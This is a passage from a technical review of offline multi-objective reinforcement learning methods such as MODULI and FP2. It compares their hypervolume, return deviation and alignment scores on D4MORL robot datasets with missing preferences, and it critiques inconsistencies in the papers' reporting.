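Small differences in these scores don't mean much. MODULI with neighbourhood scaling scores 2.01 on amateur Hopper and 2.09 on expert Hopper in the main results, but 1.98 and 2.07 in the comparison of scaling methods. These differences are at least as large as the reported standard deviations, which may therefore understate how much results vary between training runs.

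### The model or the target

The comparison of scaling methods covers two robots. The last column adds the MLP's scores.

| Hypervolume | MODULI, neighbourhood | MODULI, predicted | MODULI, global | MORvS(P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert (×10⁷) | 2.07 | 2.07 | 1.48 | 2.02 |
| Walker2d, expert (×10⁶) | 5.20 | 5.18 | 2.70 | 5.14 |
| Hopper, amateur (×10⁷) | 1.98 | 1.94 | 1.58 | 1.76 |
| Walker2d, amateur (×10⁶) | 5.03 | 4.94 | 4.02 | 4.98 |

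With global scaling, the same planner loses 28% of its hypervolume on expert Hopper and 48% on expert Walker2d. It scores well below the MLP in all four rows, so a diffusion model with an unreachable target does worse than a plain network with a reasonable one. On expert Walker2d, the planner even scores below BC(P), which reaches 3.74 without any target.

The loss is about 20% on amateur data for both robots, and larger on expert data. One reason may be that expert recordings with the same weights have nearly the same returns, so the network can identify the trade-off from either the weights or the returns, and these two inputs conflict at test time. Amateur returns vary more for the same weights, so the network has to rely on the weights.

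Global scaling improves sparsity on the amateur datasets, probably because the front has partly collapsed. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning from preference feedback, also warns about this case. But on expert data, global scaling makes sparsity about 19 times worse for Hopper and 46 times worse for Walker2d, so these fronts have large gaps as well as poor returns.

The two models are most comparable under predicted scaling, which, like the MLP's regression, estimates achievable returns from the weights. With this scaling, MODULI leads the MLP by 2% on expert Hopper and 1% on expert Walker2d. On amateur data, it leads by 10% on Hopper and trails by 1% on Walker2d. The diffusion model therefore adds little on three of the four datasets.

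The MLP's targets, which come from expert data, are also most suspect on Amateur Hopper. Neighbourhood scaling would limit those targets to returns that amateurs with similar weights had achieved. This could close some of the gap, but neither Yuan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues, who adopted the same scaling for a later policy, tried it on the MLP. Without that test, it is unclear how much of MODULI's advantage requires diffusion.

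### A later policy based on flow matching

Yang and colleagues' policy, FP2, uses rectified flow, a relative of diffusion. During training, a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)z_0+t\,x$, connects a noise sample $z_0$ to a recorded segment $x$. The network learns the direction from noise to data, $x-z_0$, and generates a new segment by following that direction in ten steps. FP2 generates states and actions together, so it needs no inverse dynamics model. It also accepts a short text, such as "strongly prioritize speed over energy efficiency", which a fixed template produces from the weights.

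After learning from all the trajectories, the planner's network trains further on only the two best layers of the dataset, which are the non-dominated trajectories and those that become non-dominated once the first layer is removed. With 30% of the data withheld, only 264 of Ant's expert trajectories are in these two layers.

Yang and colleagues also reran MODULI, which provides a check on its published scores.

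| Hypervolume | Expert: behaviour policy | Expert: MODULI rerun | Expert: FP2 | Amateur: MODULI rerun | Amateur: FP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (×10⁶) | 6.32 | 6.40 | 6.40 | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| HalfCheetah (×10⁶) | 5.79 | 5.79 | 5.79 | 5.76 | 5.78 |
| Hopper (×10⁷) | 2.09 | 2.09 | 2.10 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Three-objective Hopper (×10¹⁰) | 3.73 | 3.44 | 3.76 | 3.30 | 3.60 |
| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.26 | 3.12 | 3.08 |
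| Walker2d (×10⁶) | 5.21 | 5.19 | 5.22 | 5.07 | 5.15 |

Most of the rerun scores are within 0.02 of the originals. The main exception is expert three-objective Hopper, where MODULI drops from 3.57 to 3.44, close to the MLP's 3.42. On amateur Swimmer, MODULI drops from 3.20 to 3.12, which is still 12% above the MLP.

FP2 matches or exceeds MODULI's published hypervolume on every complete dataset except amateur Swimmer. It also matches or slightly exceeds the behaviour policy on all six expert tasks. Trained on amateur data, it recovers 95% to 100% of the expert behaviour policy's hypervolume. By this measure, D4MORL's complete datasets are close to saturated. On expert Ant, the highest score is still the 6.41 that Zhu and colleagues published for their MLP in 2023.

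These scores depend partly on access to the simulator. During the first stage of training, Yang and colleagues keep the version of the network with the highest hypervolume, and later they select on both hypervolume and an alignment score. Computing hypervolume requires running the policy in the simulator, which someone with only a fixed dataset couldn't do. Choosing the best of many noisy measurements also raises the scores a little, and the margins over the behaviour policy on most expert tasks are only about 0.01.

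The results after the first stage are further evidence on the question of model or target. By then FP2 already combines a generative model with neighbourhood scaling, yet on expert data it scores 2.01 on Hopper and 6.26 on Ant, no better than the MLP. On amateur data it scores 2.03 on Hopper and 3.52 on three-objective Hopper, well above the MLP's 1.76 and 2.77. The type of generative model seems to matter little. On expert data with gaps in the preferences, Yang and colleagues replaced flow with diffusion but kept both training stages, and no hypervolume changed by more than 0.02 in the units of the table.

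Other approaches have done worse on the expert data. Yang and colleagues adapted two value-based methods to learn from fixed multi-objective data, and neither scored above 0.02 on Hopper, though they caution that this is little evidence of how the methods perform in their intended settings. *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* instead uses diffusion to keep a value-based policy close to the recorded behaviour.

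Generative policies are also slow. Yang and colleagues measured 126 milliseconds per action for MODULI and 112 for FP2, or about eight and nine actions per second, respectively.

### Alignment with the requested weights

Yang and colleagues report a preference alignment score, which does connect returns to the weights that produced them. For weights $\omega$, a reference point $y^*$ on the front and the policy's actual result $\hat y$, it is

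$$\mathrm{PAS}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{(y^*-\omega)\cdot(\hat y-\omega)}{\lVert y^*-\omega\rVert\,\lVert\hat y-\omega\rVert}\right).$$

The score is 1 if the two points lie in the same direction from $\omega$ and 0 if they lie in opposite directions. The rerun of MODULI scores at least 0.94 on eleven of the twelve complete datasets. On amateur Hopper it scores only 0.69, although its hypervolume exceeds the behaviour policy's. On the same data, FP2 scores 0.92 before the extra training stage meant to improve alignment and 0.77 after it. A policy can therefore cover the amateur Hopper front well and still match the requested preferences poorly, at least by this measure.

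The measure ignores distance. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, the weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the reference point is (0.9, 0.9). A result of (0.6, 0.6) gets a perfect score, while (0.4, 0.4), which is only slightly worse, gets zero. Return deviation ignores direction instead, so the two scores would be more informative together.

### Why generative models stay near their data

A diffusion model learns to produce samples that resemble its training data, so it seems poorly suited to finding solutions better than the data. *The Offline-Frontier Shift* (Holly, Silber and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in offline design. The algorithm is given a dataset of designs, such as electric motor designs, with their measured objectives, and has to propose better ones without testing any.

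They define the offline-frontier shift as the average squared distance between the data and the Pareto front $\mathcal{M}$ in objective space:

$$s(P_{\text{off}})=\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim P_{\text{off}}}\big[\lVert Y-\Pi_{\mathcal{M}}(Y)\rVert_2^2\big],$$

where $P_{\text{off}}$ is the distribution of the data's objective values and $\Pi_{\mathcal{M}}(Y)$ is the projection of $Y$ onto the front. If $P_{\text{alg}}$ is the distribution of the algorithm's results, then

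$$s(P_{\text{alg}})\ \ge\ s(P_{\text{off}})-d(P_{\text{alg}},P_{\text{off}}).$$

The last term is a distance between distributions, and it must be sensitive to differences in how far points lie from the front. If the data have a shift of 4 and the results have a shift of 1, the two distributions must be at least 3 apart. A model that reproduced the data's distribution perfectly would have the same shift as the data.

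Holly and colleagues tested this on synthetic problems with known fronts, comparing generative models with evolutionary methods that search a learned model of the objectives. Hypervolume often didn't show the difference between the two types. On DTLZ1, the best method of each type had a hypervolume of 10.64, but the generative model's designs were further from the front, with a distance score of 0.40 compared with 0.25 for the evolutionary method. The generative models also stayed closer to the data.

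In a second experiment, Holly and colleagues repeatedly removed the best 10,000 designs from the data. As the shift grew from 0.461 to 0.632, the average distance score worsened from 0.33 to 0.46 for generative models and from 0.11 to 0.17 for evolutionary methods. They conclude that generative models degrade more. This is true in absolute terms, but the evolutionary methods' score worsened by a larger percentage (55% against 39%).

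The inequality is also less restrictive than it may sound. A method that returned only the best tenth of its dataset would have a very different distribution from the data without producing any new designs. A return condition has a similar effect because it steers the model towards the best recordings. Guidance may go further, as *Preference-Guided Diffusion for Multi-Objective Offline Optimization* (2025) plots guided samples for the synthetic problem ZDT2 that approach the front outside the training data. Holly and colleagues' own results for ZDT2 are partly consistent with this. Their best generative method has a slightly higher mean hypervolume than the best evolutionary one, although its designs are further from the front on average.

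Staying near the data is less of a handicap in control than in static design. A design algorithm proposes a single object once, while a control policy makes hundreds of decisions per episode and receives the robot's new state before each one. Every step can resemble something in the recordings while the whole episode is better than any of them, because the policy can leave out the random actions that made each recording worse. MODULI's result on amateur Swimmer is the clearest example.

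Static versions of the robot tasks lack this advantage because each design is a complete set of controller parameters. *Learning Where to Steer* (2026) lists results for two of these tasks. One method that relies on a learned model of the objectives scored 6.46 on Hopper and 3.74 on Swimmer, compared with 6.33 and 3.70 for the best designs in the dataset. Both gains are smaller than the standard deviation of the method's results.

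## Datasets with some preferences removed

With complete data, a policy only has to reproduce trade-offs that the data contains. Data from real users could leave out some trade-offs, which the policy would then have to infer. To test this, Yuan and colleagues deleted 30% of the trajectories from each D4MORL dataset, either in three bands inside the preference range or at its two ends. Their diffusion planner, MODULI, outperforms the older policies in most of these tests. Policies fill the gaps inside the range fairly well but are less reliable beyond the ends of the remaining data, and many of their failures don't show up in hypervolume.

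### The Shattered and Narrow datasets

To make both versions, Yuan and colleagues sort the 50,000 trajectories of a complete dataset by the first preference weight and delete 15,000, leaving 35,000. For the Shattered version, they delete 5,000 around each of three equally spaced points in the sorted list. For the Narrow version, they delete the first 7,500 and the last 7,500.

The Shattered data test interpolation, because every missing preference lies between recorded ones. The Narrow data test extrapolation, because the missing preferences lie outside the recorded range.

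A gap's width depends on the robot's range of achievable preferences. This range varies between robots, as the replication study *[Re] FairDICE* (2026) also notes. If the weights cover each range evenly, a gap is about 0.024 wide on Hopper, 0.046 on HalfCheetah and 0.083 on Swimmer.

The two tests also differ in how far the missing preferences are from the data. In a Shattered dataset, the farthest missing preference is in the middle of a gap, 5% of the range from the nearest recording. In a Narrow dataset, the farthest is 15% away. The average distance is also three times as large, so a policy could do worse on the Narrow data even if extrapolation were no harder than interpolation at the same distance.

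Sorting by one weight makes the test easier when there are three objectives. In three-objective Hopper, the weight left over from running can be split between jumping and energy saving in many ways, so a gap is only a thin strip across the triangle of preferences. Suppose running weights from 0.30 to 0.34 are missing. A request for (0.32, 0.40, 0.28) still has close neighbours in the data at (0.29, 0.42, 0.29) and (0.35, 0.38, 0.27), because the recordings on either side of the strip cover the various balances between jumping and energy saving. The Narrow version similarly deletes only the extremes of running, so it can keep recordings with almost no weight on jumping if their running weight is moderate.

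### The slider

Yuan and colleagues found that their planner tends to respond to an unseen preference with the closest behaviour in its data, which they suspect is a sign of overfitting. To address this, they add a slider, a second network with the same architecture as the planner that learns how the planner's noise prediction changes as the preference changes. They adapted the idea from Concept Sliders, a 2024 method for controlling diffusion models.

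They train the planner $\epsilon_\theta$ first and freeze it. To train the slider $\epsilon_{\theta^*}$, they move a recorded preference $\omega$ up and down by a small shift $\Delta\omega$ and compare the planner's two predictions, $\epsilon_+=\epsilon_\theta(\omega+\Delta\omega)$ and $\epsilon_-=\epsilon_\theta(\omega-\Delta\omega)$. The slider minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon_{\theta^*}(\omega)-\frac{\epsilon_+-\epsilon_-}{2\,\Delta\omega}\right\rVert_2^2\right].$$

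All three predictions use the same noisy state sequence, noise level and scaled return. The fraction is the change in predicted noise per unit change in preference. For example, if the planner predicts 0.302 at a speed weight of 0.551 and 0.298 at 0.549, the slider should output $0.004/0.002=2$. The shift $\Delta\omega$ never exceeds 0.001, which keeps the planner close to preferences it was trained on.

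At test time, the method finds the recorded preference $\omega_0$ nearest to the requested one and spreads the difference $\Delta\omega=\omega-\omega_0$ over the $S$ rounds of noise removal. The rounds count down from $i=S$ to 1. In round $i$, the planner and slider work with

$$\omega_i=\omega_0+\frac{S-i}{S}\,\Delta\omega,\qquad \tilde\epsilon_i=\hat\epsilon_\theta(x,\omega_i)+\frac{\Delta\omega}{S}\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x,\omega_i),$$

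where $x$ is the noisy sequence and $\hat\epsilon_\theta$ is the planner's prediction after guidance.

Speed weights in the complete HalfCheetah data run from about 0.17 to 0.62. If they are evenly spaced, the Narrow data end near 0.55, so a user who requests 0.60 from a policy trained on the Narrow data would be outside its training range.

1. The nearest recorded weight is 0.55. The difference is 0.05, or 0.005 for each of ten rounds.
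2. In the first round, the planner receives a weight of 0.55 and predicts, say, 0.300 for one number in the noisy sequence. If the slider outputs 2, the correction is $0.005\times2=0.01$ and the combined prediction is 0.310.
3. In the second round, the planner receives 0.555, and the slider again adds a correction for the next 0.005.
4. In the last round, the planner receives 0.595 and the slider supplies the final step to 0.60. The robot then takes the action that leads from its current state, which begins the finished sequence, to the second state.

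This procedure comes from the pseudocode. The main text instead applies the whole difference in every round, so the correction in the example would be 0.10 and the prediction 0.400. The choice could matter a great deal, because in the pseudocode the planner is given weights absent from its training data and the slider adds only a tenth of the shift at a time. If the planner treats every weight above 0.55 as 0.55, the slider's contribution may be too small to make up for it.

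In both versions, the slider extends the planner's trend in a straight line, using no other information about the missing behaviour. This may work while the robot only has to move its legs a little faster, but it is less likely to produce a new gait. Even inside a gap, the slider starts from the nearer edge instead of combining the two, so two users on opposite sides of the midpoint start from different behaviours.

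The formula is also incomplete for three objectives. With two objectives, one weight rises by as much as the other falls, so a single number describes a change in preference. With three, the preference can change in two independent directions, and the paper doesn't explain how to divide by such a change or how one slider output covers both directions.

### Hypervolume with missing preferences

Each cell in the table gives the hypervolume on the Shattered data, then on the Narrow data.

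| Hypervolume, Shattered / Narrow | MODT(P) | MORvS(P) | BC(P) | MODULI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, expert (×10⁶) | 5.88 / 5.05 | 6.38 / 6.06 | 4.76 / 4.90 | 6.39 / 6.36 |
| HalfCheetah, expert (×10⁶) | 5.69 / 5.04 | 5.73 / 5.46 | 5.66 / 4.88 | 5.78 / 5.76 |
| Hopper, expert (×10⁷) | 1.95 / 1.85 | 2.06 / 1.98 | 1.49 / 1.29 | 2.07 / 2.04 |
| Three-objective Hopper, expert (×10¹⁰) | 2.83 / 3.18 | 3.28 / 3.32 | 1.95 / 2.32 | 3.43 / 3.37 |
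| Swimmer, expert (×10⁴) | 3.20 / 3.03 | 3.24 / 3.10 | 3.19 / 3.06 | 3.24 / 3.21 |
| Walker2d, expert (×10⁶) | 5.01 / 4.75 | 5.14 / 4.85 | 3.47 / 1.88 | 5.20 / 5.10 |
| Ant, amateur (×10⁶) | 5.74 / 5.17 | 6.09 / 5.80 | 4.20 / 4.19 | 6.04 / 5.88 |
| HalfCheetah, amateur (×10⁶) | 5.61 / 4.29 | 5.74 / 5.55 | 5.54 / 5.08 | 5.75 / 5.71 |
| Hopper, amateur (×10⁷) | 1.46 / 1.73 | 1.69 / 1.69 | 1.63 / 0.94 | 2.01 / 1.99 |
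| Three-objective Hopper, amateur (×10¹⁰) | 1.48 / 1.85 | 2.84 / 2.27 | 1.34 / 2.26 | 3.02 / 2.90 |
| Swimmer, amateur (×10⁴) | 0.75 / 0.66 | 2.81 / 2.95 | 2.81 / 2.80 | 3.17 / 3.15 |
| Walker2d, amateur (×10⁶) | 3.86 / 3.24 | 4.99 / 4.83 | 3.42 / 2.83 | 5.03 / 4.91 |

MODULI has or ties for the highest hypervolume in 23 of the 24 tests. The MLP, MORvS(P), leads in the other test, Shattered amateur Ant, and beats the transformer, MODT(P), in 23 tests.

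On expert data with two objectives, MORvS(P) scores 4% to 6% lower with the ends missing than with gaps, while MODULI scores at most 2% lower. On HalfCheetah, MORvS(P) scores 5.73 million with gaps and 5.46 million with the ends missing, while MODULI scores 5.78 and 5.76 million. On expert three-objective Hopper, the three older policies score higher with the ends missing than with gaps. This is consistent with the Narrow version of that dataset being sorted by one weight, which doesn't remove every kind of extreme preference.

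Gaps have little effect on hypervolume even if a policy fails to fill them. If each gap spans a tenth of the front's range on both objectives, the area lost to it fits inside a rectangle with 1% of the range's area, so three gaps reduce hypervolume by at most 3% of that area. For the five invented policies from the first section, whose returns span 7.5 units of speed and 8 of energy, that is at most 1.8 out of a hypervolume of 66.

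Comparing these scores with the older policies' scores on complete data is risky. On expert Hopper, BC(P)'s hypervolume is 21% higher on the Shattered data than on the complete data, and MORvS(P)'s sparsity is 20,000 rather than 303,000. Deleting recordings is unlikely to make a front fifteen times denser by this measure. The complete-data scores probably date from 2023, whereas Yuan and colleagues write that they adjusted the older networks to similar sizes, between 8.6 and 9.8 million parameters. They measured MODULI themselves on both datasets, and its sparsity on Hopper changes only from 9,000 to 11,000.

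### Return deviation at the missing preferences

Return deviation compares the returns at missing preferences with those predicted by a network trained on complete expert data, so it directly measures performance in the gaps and at the ends. Lower values are better.

| Return deviation (×10³; Swimmer ×10²), Shattered / Narrow | MODT(P) | MORvS(P) | BC(P) | MODULI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, expert | 0.71 / 0.98 | 0.16 / 0.37 | 0.61 / 0.78 | 0.14 / 0.25 |
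| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.18 / 0.43 | 0.10 / 0.29 | 0.28 / 0.44 | 0.07 / 0.17 |
| Hopper, expert | 1.42 / 4.24 | 1.10 / 1.37 | 3.92 / 3.83 | 0.22 / 2.42 |
| Three-objective Hopper, expert | 1.60 / 2.48 | 1.60 / 2.24 | 3.21 / 2.49 | 1.28 / 2.38 |
| Swimmer, expert | 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.16 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.06 / 0.10 |
| Walker2d, expert | 0.86 / 1.07 | 0.65 / 1.45 | 1.72 / 1.88 | 0.15 / 0.28 |
| Ant, amateur | 0.36 / 0.77 | 0.13 / 0.27 | 1.01 / 1.93 | 0.09 / 0.53 |
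| HalfCheetah, amateur | 0.62 / 0.98 | 0.11 / 0.36 | 0.11 / 0.36 | 0.07 / 0.35 |
| Hopper, amateur | 2.51 / 1.38 | 1.76 / 2.88 | 0.99 / 5.22 | 0.49 / 1.33 |
| Three-objective Hopper, amateur | 2.86 / 2.44 | 1.29 / 1.60 | 2.87 / 1.86 | 1.01 / 1.84 |
| Swimmer, amateur | 0.94 / 1.14 | 0.40 / 0.48 | 0.35 / 0.49 | 0.29 / 0.45 |
| Walker2d, amateur | 1.44 / 1.91 | 0.37 / 1.77 | 1.18 / 1.87 | 0.35 / 0.97 |

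Return deviation and hypervolume differ most clearly on Shattered expert Hopper. MORvS(P) and MODULI have almost the same hypervolume, at 2.06 and 2.07, but their return deviations are 1.10 and 0.22. MODULI therefore comes much closer to the predicted returns at the missing preferences, which a comparison by hypervolume would miss.

The published deviations are probably plain distances, even though the formula squares them. For Narrow amateur Hopper, Yuan and colleagues describe BC(P) as collapsing to extremely low returns, and its deviation is 5,220. If that were a squared distance, the typical miss would be only 72 points on a robot whose best expert returns exceed 4,500 on at least one objective. A miss of 5,220 points fits a collapse much better. If the values are plain distances, MORvS(P) misses the predicted returns on Shattered expert Hopper by an average of 1,100 points and MODULI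 by 220.

MODULI has the lowest deviation in all twelve Shattered tests but in only eight of the Narrow ones. MORvS(P) beats it on these four:

- Narrow expert Hopper, by 1.37 to 2.42
- Narrow expert three-objective Hopper, by 2.24 to 2.38
- Narrow amateur Ant, by 0.27 to 0.53
- Narrow amateur three-objective Hopper, by 1.60 to 1.84

MODULI still has the higher hypervolume in all four cases. One possible explanation is that some of its attempts at missing preferences fail badly, which increases the return deviation but doesn't affect the hypervolume if another preference produces a better result.

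On every robot except two-objective Hopper, MODULI's deviation on expert data is 1.7 to 2.4 times as high when the ends of the preference range are missing as when there are gaps within it. A policy that repeated its nearest recorded behaviour would probably do about three times worse with the ends missing, because the missing preferences are then, on average, three times as far from the nearest recorded one. These results therefore don't show that extrapolation is intrinsically harder than interpolation.

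On two-objective expert Hopper, the deviation is eleven times as high, possibly in part because of the choice of test preferences. Only about 37 of the 501 test settings on Hopper fall within the deleted ends, while roughly 380 fall outside the achievable range. The return predictor has no training data for the latter either, and the paper doesn't specify whether the score includes them. If it does, Hopper would be affected most because it has the narrowest range.

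BC(P), which receives no target return, has a lower deviation than MORvS(P) in three of the four Swimmer tests. MORvS(P)'s linear regression may give poor targets on a robot with such a wide range of preferences.

On amateur data, MODULI's return deviation is sometimes only slightly lower than MORvS(P)'s. MODULI scores 0.35 to MORvS(P)'s 0.36 on Narrow HalfCheetah, and 0.35 to 0.37 on Shattered Walker2d. Deviation is always measured from the expert return, so both policies could be close to the best that the amateur data allow.

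### Does the slider help?

Yuan and colleagues trained MODULI with and without the slider on nine Narrow tasks. They report that the slider raises hypervolume and lowers return deviation on most of them and has little effect on sparsity. They show these results only in a radar chart that divides each score by its maximum, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. They also plot the fronts for amateur Hopper, where the slider extends the front at the ends.

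The MODULI paper says the method can patch the missing regions "partially" in the Shattered data and extend the front "slightly" in the Narrow data. This is more modest than the abstract, which claims "excellent generalization".

The table compares guidance methods by their return deviation on expert data. One method is classifier guidance, in which a separate network estimates how well a sequence matches the requested properties, and that estimate is used to steer generation. One variant uses classifier guidance for returns and MODULI's usual guidance for preferences.

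| Return deviation (×10³; Swimmer ×10²) | Shattered: slider | Shattered: combined guidance | Narrow: slider | Narrow: combined guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Hopper | 0.22 | 0.23 | 2.42 | 2.97 |
| Three-objective Hopper | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.38 | 2.45 |
| Swimmer | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 1.12 |
| Walker2d | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

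When the missing preferences are inside the range, the two methods perform almost equally on four robots, so the slider may be unnecessary for interpolation. When the ends of the range are missing, the method with the slider does better on every robot, and on Swimmer its deviation is less than a tenth of the other method's. The two methods also handle returns differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the slider.

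The comparison probably contains copying errors too. For pure classifier guidance, five of the six hypervolumes are identical on the Shattered and Narrow data, including the reported errors. On Walker2d, the hypervolume and sparsity listed for combined guidance on Shattered data match those for pure classifier guidance on Narrow data. The slider's large lead on Shattered Walker2d is therefore doubtful.

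### A later policy without a slider

Yang and colleagues tested their flow-based policy, FP2, on the same kinds of incomplete data. FP2 has no slider. To make its behaviour more sensitive to the weights, Yang and colleagues add a penalty during training,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;d_{\text{pos}}-\lambda\,d_{\text{neg}})\big],$$

where $d_{\text{pos}}$ is the squared error of the network's prediction and $d_{\text{neg}}$ is the squared difference between this prediction and the one for the nearest other preference in the batch. With $\lambda=1$, an error of 0.5 and a difference of 0.3 give a penalty of 0.2. The network can reduce the penalty by predicting more accurately or by distinguishing more sharply between similar preferences. On Shattered expert data, removing this penalty from the first training stage lowers three-objective Hopper from 3.80 to 3.33 and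 costs the other robots at most 0.06 in their usual units.

| Hypervolume on expert data, Shattered / Narrow | MODULI, published | MODULI, rerun | FP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (×10⁶) | 6.39 / 6.36 | 6.38 / 6.18 | 6.35 / 6.24 |
| HalfCheetah (×10⁶) | 5.78 / 5.76 | 5.78 / 5.74 | 5.79 / 5.79 |
| Hopper (×10⁷) | 2.07 / 2.04 | 2.07 / 2.07 | 2.08 / 2.10 |
| Three-objective Hopper (×10¹⁰) | 3.43 / 3.37 | 3.33 / 3.15 | 3.70 / 3.81 |
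| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 3.24 / 3.21 | 3.24 / 3.16 | 3.26 / 3.26 |
| Walker2d (×10⁶) | 5.20 / 5.10 | 5.20 / 5.13 | 5.22 / 5.22 |

FP2 beats the rerun of MODULI in eleven of these twelve tests and the published scores in ten. Its Narrow scores on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d are the same as its scores on complete data, so it seems to lose nothing when the ends are missing.

Yang and colleagues also measured hypervolume using only the preferences they had withheld, and these results are less impressive. They compared FP2 as it stood with a copy that trained for another 1,000 steps on the best withheld trajectories, and with a new network that trained on those trajectories alone. (A separate list of settings gives 100,000 steps for this extra stage.)

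| Hypervolume at withheld preferences, expert data | Gaps: FP2 | Gaps: extra training | Ends: FP2 | Ends: extra training | Ends: new network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (×10⁶) | 5.70 | 5.83 | 5.40 | 5.65 | 5.17 |
| HalfCheetah (×10⁶) | 5.69 | 5.73 | 5.47 | 5.54 | 5.15 |
| Hopper (×10⁷) | 1.95 | 1.89 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Three-objective Hopper (×10¹⁰) | 3.63 | 3.66 | 2.42 | 2.55 | 1.92 |
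| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 3.03 | 3.09 | 2.41 | 2.91 | 2.46 |
| Walker2d (×10⁶) | 4.87 | 5.05 | 2.46 | 3.93 | 3.65 |

In the gaps, FP2 already reaches at least 96% of the score it gets after extra training. At the ends, it reaches 95% or more on four robots, but only 83% on Swimmer and 63% on Walker2d. The new network beats FP2 clearly on Walker2d and very slightly on Swimmer. The Swimmer scores vary too much between runs to establish a difference, but on Walker2d the difference between FP2 and its retrained copy is far larger than the reported errors.

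Yet FP2's hypervolume on Narrow Walker2d is 5.22 million, slightly above the 5.21 million of the policies that produced the complete data. Good results at other preferences evidently offset the poor ones at the ends. This is the strongest evidence that a policy can match the experts' hypervolume while performing poorly for some users.

Yang and colleagues used simulator tests to choose which version of FP2 to keep, which may also have helped it here. If those tests covered the full range of weights, as the final evaluation does, they included the preferences removed from the dataset.

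On Shattered expert Hopper, the rerun of MODULI gets only 0.43 on their alignment score, compared with 0.99 on the complete data, although Yuan and colleagues report a low return deviation for the same task. FP2 scores 0.56 overall and 0.54 at the withheld preferences, so it must do about as poorly at the recorded ones. Gaps in the data don't obviously explain this. FP2 scored 0.92 after its first training stage, so the second stage, which trains on the best trajectories, made alignment worse here. On the Narrow version, the second stage raised the score from 0.90 to 0.96.

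### Comparing scores across papers

The reruns of MODULI differ from the published results by more than the reported errors suggest. On Narrow expert Ant, the published hypervolume is 6.36 million and the rerun's is 6.18 million, although the two papers report errors of no more than 0.01. On Shattered amateur three-objective Hopper, the published value is 3.02 and the rerun's is 3.23. A new method's lead of 1% or 2% over a published score could easily come from a difference in training or evaluation.

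The two papers also share only two measures, hypervolume and sparsity. Yuan and colleagues also report return deviation, while Yang and colleagues report alignment. *[Re] FairDICE* describes D4MORL's distributions as uniform, narrow and wide, but its "narrow" refers to how the original weights were spread, not to Yuan and colleagues' deletions.

The two papers may not have used the same data. Yang and colleagues write in their main text that they adopt the Shattered and Narrow datasets, but their appendix describes keeping a random 70% of the trajectories. Random deletion would leave trajectories at nearly every preference, so a policy would not need to interpolate or extrapolate.

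Yang and colleagues' own counts suggest that the appendix is wrong. The complete expert HalfCheetah data contain 1,547 non-dominated trajectories. A random 70% sample would keep about 1,083 of them, and all of those would remain non-dominated. They count only 970, which is too few to be plausible under random sampling. Some results on the amateur data also look suspicious. On the Narrow data, FP2's hypervolume and error are identical before and after the second training stage on all six robots, even though its alignment score changes on most of them.

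### Missing data and sparse data

Deleting 30% of the trajectories tests what happens when part of the preference range has no data. It is a weak test of sparse data, because the remaining preferences have as many trajectories as before.

If a gap contained ten trajectories instead of none, the policy would have examples of the right behaviour, but possibly too few to learn it reliably or to average out the noise in amateur actions. Neighbourhood scaling could also fail, since it scales each return relative to those of trajectories with similar weights. With only one trajectory in the neighbourhood, the highest and lowest returns are the same, so scaling would mean dividing by zero. Yang and colleagues add a small constant to avoid this, but the scaled return still doesn't show whether the trajectory is good.

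Removing a range of preference weights doesn't always remove the matching behaviour, either. Yuan and colleagues delete trajectories by their preference weights, not their returns, so in amateur data a noisy trajectory with a weight just outside a gap may have returns that belong inside it. A robot that sprints also passes through slower speeds as it accelerates, so the remaining trajectories may contain some of the movements needed for a missing compromise.

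An online learner could collect more data for the preferences it handles badly. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that sample preferences evenly and others that favour more informative ones. Neither approach can add behaviour that is missing from a fixed dataset.

Smaller and more fragmented datasets would be a useful next test. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) proposes MAPEX, which extracts fronts from separate fixed datasets about a hundredth the size of D4MORL's. Its setting is closer to a few specialists' recordings with little in between than to tens of thousands of trajectories with three narrow gaps. The paper also lists DiffMORL, a 2025 diffusion method, among those that aim to generalise across preferences.

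## Data from unknown or single preferences

Every policy described so far learned from trajectories labelled with preference weights. Real-world data rarely has such labels. A log of human driving records speed and fuel use, but not how much each mattered to the driver. The data may also reflect only one preference, for example if all of a company's drivers had the same priorities. In simulation, policies that estimate the value of actions perform better with such data than policies conditioned on a target return. Evidence from hospital records, where researchers cannot try out a policy, is much weaker.

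### Demonstrations made for someone else

A recording of a robot saving energy is a poor lesson for a policy that is supposed to sprint. *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* calls such a recording a preference-inconsistent demonstration. The problem affects methods that combine value estimates with imitation, such as TD3+BC. In this method, one network, the critic, estimates the return that follows each action, and another, the actor, minimises

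$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[Q_\omega(s,a')\big]+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a'-a\rVert^2\big],$$

where $a'$ is the actor's action, $a$ the recorded one, $Q_\omega$ the critic's estimate of the weighted return, and $\kappa$ the strength of imitation. The second term keeps the actor close to actions whose results are in the data. It doesn't depend on the preference weights.

The researchers used TD3+BC on amateur Ant and expert Hopper from D4MORL to train one policy for each of the two extreme preferences, (1, 0) and (0, 1). When both policies learned from the whole dataset, their returns were very similar, and worse than those of the behaviour policies. The researchers then kept only the 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of trajectories whose labels were closest to the target preference, and performance gradually improved.

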